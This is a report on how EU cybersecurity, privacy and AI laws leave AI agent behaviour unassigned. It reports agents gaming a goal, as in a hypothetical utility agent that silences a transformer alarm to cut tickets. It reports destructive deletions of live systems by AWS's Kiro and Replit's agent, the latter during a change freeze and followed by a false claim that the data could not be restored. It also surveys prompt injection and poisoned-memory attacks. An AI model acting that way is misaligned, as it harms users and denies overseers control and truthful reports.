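# AI agent behaviours that cybersecurity, privacy and AI laws leave unassigned

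## The laws involved and what counts as a gap

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through outside tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment service, with little human involvement. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, write and install software and pay invoices. Four European Union laws are relevant to most of this activity: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the NIS2 Directive, which deals with the security of networks and information systems. The AI Act mostly regulates systems according to the purpose for which a company sells them, the Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, the GDPR regulates the use of personal data, and NIS2 regulates certain kinds of organisation that depend on the technology. Because none of these laws is built around an agent's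 actions, an agent can cause harm in an area that several of them cover without any of them requiring anyone to prevent the harm, notice it or report it to an authority.

### What an agent is in law

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies five traits of an AI agent. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and puts them in order. It uses outside software, which distinguishes it from a language model that only produces text. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, though some agents stop for confirmation every time and others never do. It changes things beyond its own output, for example by sending a message, writing to a database or moving money. It also adjusts its plan based on the results, such as by retrying or passing the matter to a person.

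The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". An agent meets every element of this definition. Nannini and colleagues think legislators left the category out deliberately, because they wanted a definition by function that would not need rewriting whenever engineers found a new way to build AI. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes much the same view. It says that people use the term "AI agent" for different kinds of artefact, but that the existing definitions are wide enough to cover them, so the rules on AI systems and general-purpose models apply. The Commission adds that its thinking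 about agents is still preliminary.

An agent usually consists of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task, and a system around it that supplies the tools, memory and instructions. The AI Act regulates the model and the system separately. The company that trained the model, the company that sells the agent and the business that uses it each have different duties, and they may not know one another.

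The word "agentic" entered the AI Act in 2026, when the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment added a list of codes that testing bodies use to state which technologies they are competent to examine. "Agentic AI" appears in that list, undefined, under a heading for emerging technologies. The code imposes no obligations on anyone who makes an agent. It is also used only alongside codes for biometric systems and for AI in regulated products, so it would never apply to an agent that ranks job applicants.

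### What each law protects, and whom it binds

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. It mainly binds providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which carry the Act's fullest duties. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, and others serve listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. The third level covers systems with transparency duties only, and the fourth covers everything else. A system's level depends mostly on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in the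 instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same agent is high-risk when a company sells it to sort CVs and lightly regulated when the company sells it to arrange meetings, even if it behaves identically in both settings.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. A model is classed as having systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations or if the European Commission designates it, and the Commission can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding. The provider must then evaluate the model, test it against attack, keep it secure and report serious incidents, whatever anyone later builds on it.

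The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) protects the security of products with digital elements, meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network, along with the remote data processing it needs. It applies when a product is supplied in the course of business, and it mainly binds manufacturers. They must design the product securely and deal with its vulnerabilities for as long as they support it. They must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. A severe incident needs no attacker, but it must threaten the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or make it possible for malicious code to get in or run. These two categories don't clearly cover an agent that does damage through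 access its owner gave it, since there may be no intruder and arguably no flaw.

The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover some agents that run entirely in the cloud, although the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) counts most agents as covered because they are standalone software with a network connection. The Act covers cloud services only where they form part of a product for which the manufacturer is responsible. The European Union otherwise left them to NIS2, which applies to cloud providers of medium size and above. A small company whose customers reach its agent only through a website could therefore be outside both laws. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes free and open-source software unless its maker earns money from it.

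The GDPR protects people whose personal data others handle. It binds controllers, who decide why and how to use the data, and processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. Processing personal data is enough to trigger the law, and an agent with access to a mailbox or a customer list does so as soon as it starts work, which is why Mishcon de Reya calls the obligation near-universal. The controller needs a lawful ground for the processing, must keep the data secure, must assess risky processing in advance and must report certain breaches. The law also limits purely automated decisions that seriously affect a person. The GDPR covers more of agents' everyday behaviour than any of the other three laws, but it does not cover damage that involves no personal data, or purely household activity.

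NIS2 protects the continuity of services society depends on, such as energy, transport, health care and digital infrastructure. It binds organisations in listed sectors, generally those of medium size or larger, through the national laws that implement it. They must manage risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers, and report significant incidents. Whether these duties cover an agent therefore depends on who uses it. A hospital that lets an agent manage its servers has NIS2 duties, but the agent's maker has them only if it also belongs to a listed sector, as a cloud provider may.

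### From a requirement in law to a product on sale

The Cyber Resilience Act and the high-risk part of the AI Act are product laws that follow the same sequence the EU uses for toys and lifts. The GDPR and NIS2 instead place continuing duties on organisations.

Essential requirements are broad results that legislators write into the law itself. For example, a high-risk AI system must be accurate and secure enough for its purpose, and people must be able to oversee it. Engineers cannot test a product against requirements this broad, so the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write harmonised standards, which turn the requirements into methods, records and measurements. For the AI Act, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards institutes.

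A finished standard has no special legal force until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, but no others. In practice, an authority that objects to a product that followed the standard has to explain why the standard was not enough. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that meets the requirements in another way must justify its approach without the presumption.

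Before a product is sold, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the essential requirements. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit, the provider does this check itself. Among those uses, only biometric systems can require an outside body. AI inside regulated products follows the procedure in the older law for that product. Where that law lets a manufacturer who has followed harmonised standards skip the outside body, the European Union adds a condition. The manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Whether an outside body assesses the product can therefore depend on whether the manufacturer has applied such standards or specifications.

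The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and sells the product. From that point, market surveillance authorities may demand documents, order corrections or take the product off the market. For AI systems, these are usually national bodies. Since the 2026 amendments, however, the Commission's AI Office has supervised the provider where one company or group makes both the agent and the model beneath it, with exceptions for some sectors. An unrelated business that uses the agent still answers to its national authority. This process is designed for products that stay more or less as they were when assessed. A new assessment is required after a substantial modification, meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose.

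The two product laws overlap at one point, cybersecurity. A high-risk AI system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, provided the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection the AI Act requires. This rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the manufacturer of an agent that is well defended against intruders must still show separately that it works properly.

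For AI, most of the harmonised standards that form the middle of this sequence do not exist so far. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points their providers to a code of practice instead, but the European Parliament notes that a code cannot give the presumption of conformity.

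### The amended timetable

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to apply that August. The European Union said it postponed them because the standards and the appointment of national authorities were late.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: definitions and the first eight banned practices |
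| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: most transparency duties, and enforcement by the Commission against providers of general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
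| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the deadline for countries to write NIS2 into national law passed in October 2024.

Reporting duties already apply under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* rules. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an event and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, these duties cover products already on the market, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports, whereas the other duties will apply to a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially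 modifies it.

The AI Act has nothing comparable for agents yet. It defines a serious incident fairly broadly, as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. But this reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the European Union has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, it seems, no agent is high-risk in law and no agent provider has to report serious incidents. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to report them.

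A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type with no new duties until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, but if its makers intend it for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

### Four reasons why nobody is responsible

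An unassigned behaviour is something an agent does that no current law obliges any identifiable party to prevent, detect or report. The definition excludes liability for compensation. Contract law or the EU's product liability rules may well make somebody pay after the damage, and that prospect makes people careful, but it is different from a duty that an authority can enforce before anyone is hurt. The definition also excludes duties that do not yet apply, so a gap that closes in December 2027 counts as a gap until then, though it is less worrying than one with no closing date.

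A behaviour can end up unassigned for four reasons. A hypothetical agent that makes bookings and buys supplies illustrates all four.

*It lies outside every law's scope.* A volunteer gives the agent away as open-source software, and a man runs it at home to get a table at a popular restaurant. It reserves forty tables on restaurants' websites and he uses one. His use is private, so he is not a deployer under the AI Act. That Act also exempts most open-source systems that are not high-risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act excludes software that earns its maker nothing. The GDPR does not cover household activity, there is no organisation for NIS2 to bind, and the nuisance is far too small to count as a systemic risk of the underlying model. Legislators made several of these exclusions deliberately, to spare hobbyists and volunteers, so such a gap is not necessarily a mistake.

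*The agent is in scope, but the trigger is not met.* A company sells a paid version of the agent. A hotel installs it, and the agent orders €40,000 worth of linen that nobody wanted. The agent is clearly an AI system and a product with digital elements, so the laws apply to it. But they require nothing about the linen order, because buying linen is not a high-risk use, no intruder exploited anything, and no data or function lost its protection.

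*The duty falls on someone who cannot act on it.* The hotel uses the same agent to rank job applicants. This is a high-risk use, and because the hotel has changed the agent's purpose, it becomes the provider and must carry out the conformity assessment from December 2027. The Omnibus obliges the original maker to help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the maker has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence to that effect in the product's terms leaves the hotel without the means to perform its duty. (Suppliers of free and open-source tools are similarly exempt from making the written agreement under which other suppliers give a high-risk provider information and technical access.) Even if the hotel is to blame for not reading the terms, the applicants still face a system that nobody could properly assess.

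*The duty exists, but nobody knows how to show compliance.* Now suppose the maker itself markets the agent for recruitment, and the agent's memory of past hires changes its rankings from week to week. The maker must show that the agent is accurate and that people can oversee it, but there is no finished standard for either. It must also judge when the accumulated changes amount to a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements.

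In the last two situations the law names a responsible party, but they still count as gaps because a duty does little about the behaviour if its holder cannot perform it or nobody can check it. Read strictly, the conclusion about drifting agents would mean that the law accidentally bans selling them for high-risk uses. But for some of these uses, including recruitment, providers do their own assessments, so such agents are more likely to go on sale anyway, with paperwork that no authority can check against an agreed test.

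## Mapping agent actions to laws: what the fullest crosswalk leaves out

Before a company can make its AI agent comply with the law, it has to work out which laws apply. Many companies use a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one law or framework to those of another, or to the actions or risks they cover. Nannini and colleagues published what is probably the fullest crosswalk for agents in April 2026. It covers the AI Act, its draft standards and about ten other EU laws.

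### From actions to laws

Most agents are designed similarly, so design is a poor guide to which laws apply. Nannini and colleagues instead look at the field an agent works in, the kinds of external action it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect.

The crosswalk sorts agents into nine kinds: customer service, recruitment, coding, finance, sales and marketing, research, IT operations, health care and personal assistance. For each kind, it lists typical actions, the systems the agent connects to and the laws that may apply as a result. A finance agent, for example, reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders, sends them for approval and triggers payment. The GDPR applies because the invoices contain data about employees and suppliers. If the agent also judges whether people are creditworthy, it is a high-risk system under the AI Act, and if it gives investment advice,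 the EU's rules on investment services apply too.

A provider then lists every tool its own agent can use and asks four questions about each one:

- Does the tool process personal data? If so, the GDPR applies.
- Does it work with a connected product, such as a smart meter, or with a service tied to one? If so, the Data Act applies, which governs access to the data these products generate.
- Does it publish or moderate content on an online platform? If so, the Digital Services Act applies.
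- Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine, finance or energy? If so, that sector's laws apply, including NIS2 where relevant.

The combined answers for all the tools give the list of laws that apply to the agent. Separate steps determine whether the agent is high-risk under the AI Act and whether it is itself a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The procedure has twelve steps and ends with monitoring after sale.

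Mapping an agent's actions to laws reveals duties that a provider could easily miss by reading only the AI Act. An agent that reads someone's inbox to draft replies is processing private communications, which the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects separately from the GDPR. A company whose agent helps a bank assess loan applicants may count as a technology supplier under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. The bank would then have to impose some of DORA's requirements on the company by contract.

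### An IT agent at an energy utility

Nannini and colleagues' worked examples include an IT operations agent at an energy utility. It monitors the control systems that run the utility's equipment and fixes faults through direct access to them. Suppose it has one tool for reading control-system data, another for restarting and patching servers, a third for opening tickets and calling out engineers, and a fourth for reading customers' smart meters.

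All four tools operate in the energy sector, so NIS2 applies. The ticketing tool handles engineers' names and phone numbers, so the GDPR applies to it. Both the GDPR and the Data Act apply to the smart-meter tool. The agent publishes nothing on a platform, so the Digital Services Act does not apply. Under NIS2, the utility must manage the risks to its systems, including risks from suppliers such as the agent's maker. It must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

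Nannini and colleagues also class an IT agent as high-risk if it works on critical infrastructure. The AI Act's list is narrower and covers only AI systems that serve as safety components in running such infrastructure. An agent that can restart the servers controlling a substation may well qualify, while one that only patches the billing system probably does not. From December 2027, the maker of a qualifying agent will have to manage the agent's risks, make it keep logs and allow for human oversight.

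Now suppose the utility tells the agent to reduce the number of open tickets. The agent discovers that the control-system tool also lets it change settings, and it raises the temperature at which a transformer alarm goes off. The alarm goes off less often, which reduces the number of tickets. Nothing has broken yet, no personal data has leaked and no intruder is involved.

The list of applicable laws is the same as before, but it does not show who must act on the silenced alarm. The utility is probably responsible for preventing this under its general NIS2 duty to manage risks. Nobody has to report it, because there has been no significant incident, and the maker has no high-risk duties yet. If a furniture chain used the same agent and it silenced warnings about a failing stock system, not even the duty of prevention would apply, because NIS2 does not cover furniture shops.

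### Behaviour that nobody listed

Nannini and colleagues name three risks that they expect the AI Act's standards to leave uncovered: agents that delegate work to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, and tools that an agent discovers while running. Each can lead an agent to do things that its provider never assessed. A provider could meet every standard and still have no presumption of conformity for these risks. The Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties only once standards or similar tools were available, but the EU chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore apply from December 2027 even if no standard covers these three risks by then.

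The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are unlikely to fill the gap. Of the 41 standards in the programme, 26 cover particular product categories, none of which is AI agents. The general standards cover matters such as secure default settings, access control and encryption, but not language models misled by text on a web page. According to Nannini and colleagues, separate committees are writing the cybersecurity standards for the two Acts, with no formal coordination and no published mapping between the two sets. The maker of a coding agent would have to produce that mapping itself.

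The method also has limits. Its four questions deal with each tool separately, but much of what an agent does depends on the order in which it combines them. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can follow up to *k^n* different paths, or a million with ten tools and six steps. Reading a meter and opening a ticket are each harmless, but if the utility's agent copies a household's electricity use into a ticket that outside contractors can read, it has disclosed personal data. The utility can at least see from the list that the GDPR applies to both tools. It gets no such warning about the transformer alarm, because nobody listed changing the alarm settings as an action.

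Listing actions is even harder for a company that sells a general platform to which customers connect their own tools. Nannini and colleagues advise such a company either to block high-risk uses, in the software as well as the contract, or to design for the most strictly regulated use it can foresee. This advice is sensible, but it prepares the company only for a category of use, and the company still does not know which actions the agent will take.

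The evidence about the draft standards is weaker than that about the laws. In early 2026, only the quality management draft had been through public consultation, and the other main drafts were confidential. Nannini and colleagues therefore infer what each standard should contain from the article of the AI Act it supports. For example, because the Act requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised use, they infer that the cybersecurity standard must deal with an agent's access rights. That is plausible, but a committee can interpret a broad article in many ways or leave a difficult subject for a later edition. Their table gives a few details of the confidential cybersecurity draft, including an example in which an email agent needs permission only to read messages, but outsiders could not check these details.

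### Starting from failures

Security researchers usually work in the opposite direction, collecting the ways agents go wrong and then looking for defences. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers, including 51 on attack methods and 60 on defence methods. It describes six routes of attack, grouped by how much access the attacker has. An outsider can plant instructions or false data where an agent will read them, or tamper with a tool. Someone who can write to the agent directly can add instructions to a user's request. An attacker with access to the agent's internals can corrupt its model or memory.

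These attacks exploit seven kinds of risk. Kim and colleagues find that the risks grow as designers give an agent more freedom, for instance by letting it choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. The table shows how these risks apply to the utility's agent and adds the duties in force in December 2026.

| Risk | Hypothetical example at the utility | Who must do something about it |
|---|---|---|
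| Many untrusted sources of input | The agent takes repair advice from public websites | The utility must manage the risk (NIS2) |
| Following the wrong instructions | It obeys text that an outsider put in a ticket | The utility must manage the risk and report a significant incident (NIS2); if the agent is a product with digital elements, its maker must report an actively exploited vulnerability (Cyber Resilience Act) |
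| Uncontrolled flow of data | It includes details of the control network in a web search | The utility must manage the risk and report a significant incident (NIS2) |
| Model mistakes | It installs a patch meant for a different server | The utility must manage the risk and report a significant incident (NIS2) |
| Leaks of private data | It copies a household's meter readings into a contractor's ticket | The utility must protect the data and report the breach unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk (GDPR) |
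| Unintended actions and corrupted data | It raises the threshold of a transformer alarm | The utility must manage the risk, but has nothing to report until there is a significant incident (NIS2) |
| Exhausted resources | It keeps renting cloud servers and runs up a large bill | Probably nobody, unless services or data suffer |

Starting from the agent's possible failures shows that most of the protection comes from one general duty in NIS2, which falls on the utility. The maker appears in only one row, and the table would be mostly empty for a business outside the NIS2 sectors. The agent looks better regulated when examined tool by tool, because that method turns up three laws that apply to it.

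Nannini and colleagues use this kind of research to judge the draft AI Act standards. They write that Kim and colleagues identify five categories of threat and that the standards substantively address only two. However, Kim and colleagues have seven categories of risk, and the five come from a different survey, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*. They are:

- prompt injection and jailbreaks, meaning text that makes a model ignore its instructions or safety rules
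- autonomous hacking and abuse of tools
- threats that arise between agents, or in the protocols they use to communicate
- problems with the interfaces and environments in which agents work
- concerns about governance and autonomy

Nannini and colleagues count two subjects as covered, prompt injection and the management of access rights, but the second is a defence rather than one of the five categories. This mix-up is a reason not to rely on "two out of five", though it does not close the gap in coverage. Their comparison also depends on drafts that they could not quote.

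Chhabra and colleagues describe failures that involve no attacker. A vaguely worded request can accidentally override an agent's standing instructions, and a long conversation can change how it behaves. In one test they cite, GPT-4, now an old model, kept entering the same search phrase until it ran out of permitted steps. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties would not cover these failures unless they also compromised the product's security.

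OWASP, a non-profit group known for its lists of software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows that the list includes hijacked goals, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The security company NeuralTrust adds cascading failures and rogue agents, which are also on the list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the list draws on real incidents, and that the past year's failures include systems that collapsed because one agent's false belief spread through a whole workflow. Reviewers from the European Commission and NIST, the US standards agency, examined OWASP's work before publication, but Nannini and colleagues say it came too late for the drafting of the AI Act's cybersecurity standard.

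*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a newer catalogue, lists 284 attacks and 452 safeguards, with 660 links between them. These links can help an engineer choose a safeguard, but they do not settle who is legally obliged to install one. The catalogue also covers only malicious attacks, so it leaves out an agent that raises an alarm threshold to please its owner. Lists of failures include behaviour that a list of permitted actions misses, but people who study attackers write most of them, so they tend to miss failures that involve no attacker.

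### Overlaps and gaps

*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the European Parliament's industry committee, compares the laws with one another and assesses their overlaps and gaps. It concludes that each law is well targeted individually but that together they create significant complexity. According to MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem*, the study aimed to find out whether the laws in combination cause uncertainty, duplicated duties or uneven burdens. Agence Europe's *AI Act, GDPR, DMA* reports that the study found several redundancies in impact assessments.

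Nannini and colleagues give an example of duplicate reporting in which a health-care agent exposes patient data through a compromised connection. The hospital may have to warn one authority within 24 hours under NIS2 and notify another within 72 hours under the GDPR, using different forms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports, which would save the hospital work. It would make no difference to the transformer alarm, because nobody has to report it.

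It is probably easier to get legislators to deal with overlaps than with gaps. A company that has to file the same information twice knows about the problem and has a reason to complain. A gap puts no burden on companies, and the people it affects may not find out until something goes wrong.

### The voluntary route in the United States

The United States has no general AI law comparable to the AI Act. NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, along with crosswalks that match it to other documents, such as the international standard for AI management systems and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. The crosswalks let a company reuse work it has already done, but they do not assign responsibility for an agent's behaviour, because nobody has to follow the framework unless a law or contract requires it. A state law can give such a framework some legal effect. Nannini and colleagues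 cite Colorado's AI law, which offers a defence linked to recognised standards, although officials there were trying to repeal and replace it in March 2026.

By August 2025 NIST was working on security controls for AI systems, including a planned set for agents. In February 2026 it launched a broader programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the goal as agents that people can adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users and that work with one another. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, its early output included a request for information on securing agents, a concept paper on identity and listening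 sessions, with responses due in March and April 2026. These sought advice and imposed no requirements.

The work on identity could still help to assign responsibility, since tracing an action to a company requires knowing which agent took it and for whom. The request for information also covered specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal literally but in a way that nobody wanted. The raised alarm threshold is an example. A voluntary programme can address a new kind of behaviour without waiting for legislation, but it cannot require the maker of the utility's agent to act.

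### The argument that existing law is enough

The European Commission's preliminary view is that the AI Act already covers agents, because its definitions are broad enough to include new designs. Some of the Act's rules apply whatever a system's risk level, including the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which the Commission's AI Office considers "particularly relevant" to agents. The AI Office says that the systemic-risk measures in the code of practice for general-purpose models already take account of agents.

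The utility example partly supports the Commission. Only NIS2 made anyone responsible for the alarm, and it did so because it imposed a broad duty to manage risk instead of trying to list every possible failure. The GDPR has been similarly adaptable. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority confirmed, in 71 pages of guidance on agents, that an organisation that deploys an agent and decides why and how the agent uses personal data remains responsible, however autonomous the agent is. The Dutch authority took the same view that month, and neither needed a new law.

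But a broad law only helps if it gives someone a duty that fits the behaviour. Nannini and colleagues agree with the Commission that agents are AI systems under the AI Act, but disagree about how much protection that provides. Most of the Act's broad duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act's duties are about security. The furniture chain's agent meets the definition of an AI system, but that does not oblige anyone to notice that it has silenced the warnings about the stock system.

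Broad duties also need explanation, and the Commission has been slow to provide it. It missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk. It must also issue guidance on substantial modifications, but Nannini and colleagues found in April that it had no timetable and no plans to include agents. They also cite a 2025 prediction by the Future Society, a think tank, that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They advise providers to interpret the law themselves until guidance arrives, record their reasons and be prepared to change their approach.

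## A coding agent deletes a live system it was allowed to change

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let a coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro deleted the system's environment, meaning the software and settings it needed to run, in order to rebuild it. The Financial Times reported that the resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Like the hypothetical agent at the energy utility, Kiro caused the damage without an intruder, using access its owner had given it.

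### Amazon's account and the newspaper's

The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's findings. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them that engineer's permissions. The engineer did not need a colleague's approval for the changes, although AWS would normally have required it. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

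Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The region was in mainland China, and no customer had enquired about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. It called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

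The two accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. In its post, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The engineer's permissions may have been too broad, and deleting the environment may also have been a bad way to make the changes. Both accounts have limits as evidence, since the newspaper relied on anonymous employees and Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro. Amazon sells Kiro by monthly subscription and wanted 80 percent of its own developers to use it every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a later series of outages first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

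A similar deletion had happened in July 2025 at Replit, a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent when it wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the software still allowed the agent to make them. The agent's messages then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it by hand. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. At Amazon, by contrast, nobody had forbidden the change, as far as anyone has reported.

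### Tool misuse without an attacker

Security specialists call this "tool misuse", meaning that an agent does harm with a tool it has permission to use. An attacker can cause it by planting instructions, but it can also happen without an attacker.

When an agent sends a delete command under an engineer's identity, the access-control system allows it if the identity is genuine and the engineer's role includes the right to delete. The system does not check whether deleting everything is a sensible way to make a particular change while customers are using the service. Engineers routinely delete and rebuild test environments, often because it is the quickest way to clear a fault, but the same command on a live system cuts customers off. Intrusion-detection software is unlikely to help, because the command is valid and appears to come from a legitimate user.

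Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count does not show how often agents go wrong, but these are clearly not isolated accidents. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that an agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, while people online blamed Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

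### Whether a cloud agent is a product

EU law hardly applied to the Amazon outage, which happened in China nine months before the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began. A more useful question is what the law would require if the same outage happened in a European AWS region in December 2026.

In July 2026 the Commission published guidance on what the Cyber Resilience Act counts as a product. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects authorities to rely on it to read the rules consistently. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software counts as a product only if a company supplies it so that users can operate it on their side, for example by installing it. Software that users only access remotely is generally not a product.

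The Act therefore does not cover Cost Explorer, the system that Kiro deleted. Kiro itself is probably a product under the Act, because Amazon sells it and developers install it on their own computers. The Act also covers the remote processing that an installed agent needs, if the manufacturer developed it or took responsibility for its development. But many manufacturers rent their agent's language model from another company, and the Act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. It may therefore not cover the model, which selects the agent's actions.

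An agent that people use only through a browser, as many Replit users do, is generally outside the Act. Mishcon de Reya's view that the Act covers most agents therefore looks too broad after the July guidance. But if the same company releases a phone app that cannot work without the agent, the remote service comes into scope along with the app, even though the agent has the same power to delete things in both versions. The Act's preamble gives nearly the same example, a mobile app that needs access to its manufacturer's database.

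For a company too small for NIS2, the choice between a browser and an app can therefore decide whether either security law applies.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act counts as an event

If the agent is a product, its manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, but the deletion does not clearly fit either category.

The European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Under EU law, any event that might damage a system can be a cyber threat, even without an attacker. An agent's tendency to delete live systems could arguably count as a susceptibility, although "exploit" is an odd word to use when nobody exploited it. But an actively exploited vulnerability requires a malicious actor, and there was none at Amazon or Replit, so neither company would have had an actively exploited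 vulnerability to report.

An incident can be severe without a malicious actor if it threatens the product's ability to protect "sensitive or important data or functions". On a broad reading, an agent that wipes a customer's database has failed to protect the availability of important data. The preamble suggests a narrower reading, describing severe incidents as ones that affect the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance in a way that could increase the risk to users, such as when an attacker inserts malicious code into the channel for security updates.

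The preamble is not binding, but courts use it to interpret the rest of a law. The narrow reading also fits the definition better, because an agent that deletes a customer's system with valid permission may still protect its own data and functions. A manufacturer that followed the narrow reading would not have to report the deletion. It could do so voluntarily, since the Act lets anyone notify the authorities of incidents and near misses, and a notification does not in itself increase liability.

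If the broad reading prevailed, the manufacturer would have to meet the Act's 24-hour, 72-hour and one-month reporting deadlines. Its first warning would have to state whether it suspected a malicious or unlawful act, and its final report would have to give the likely root cause. It would also have to inform the affected users. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The manufacturer of a coding agent may never reach that point, because it may not hear about a deletion unless the customer complains.

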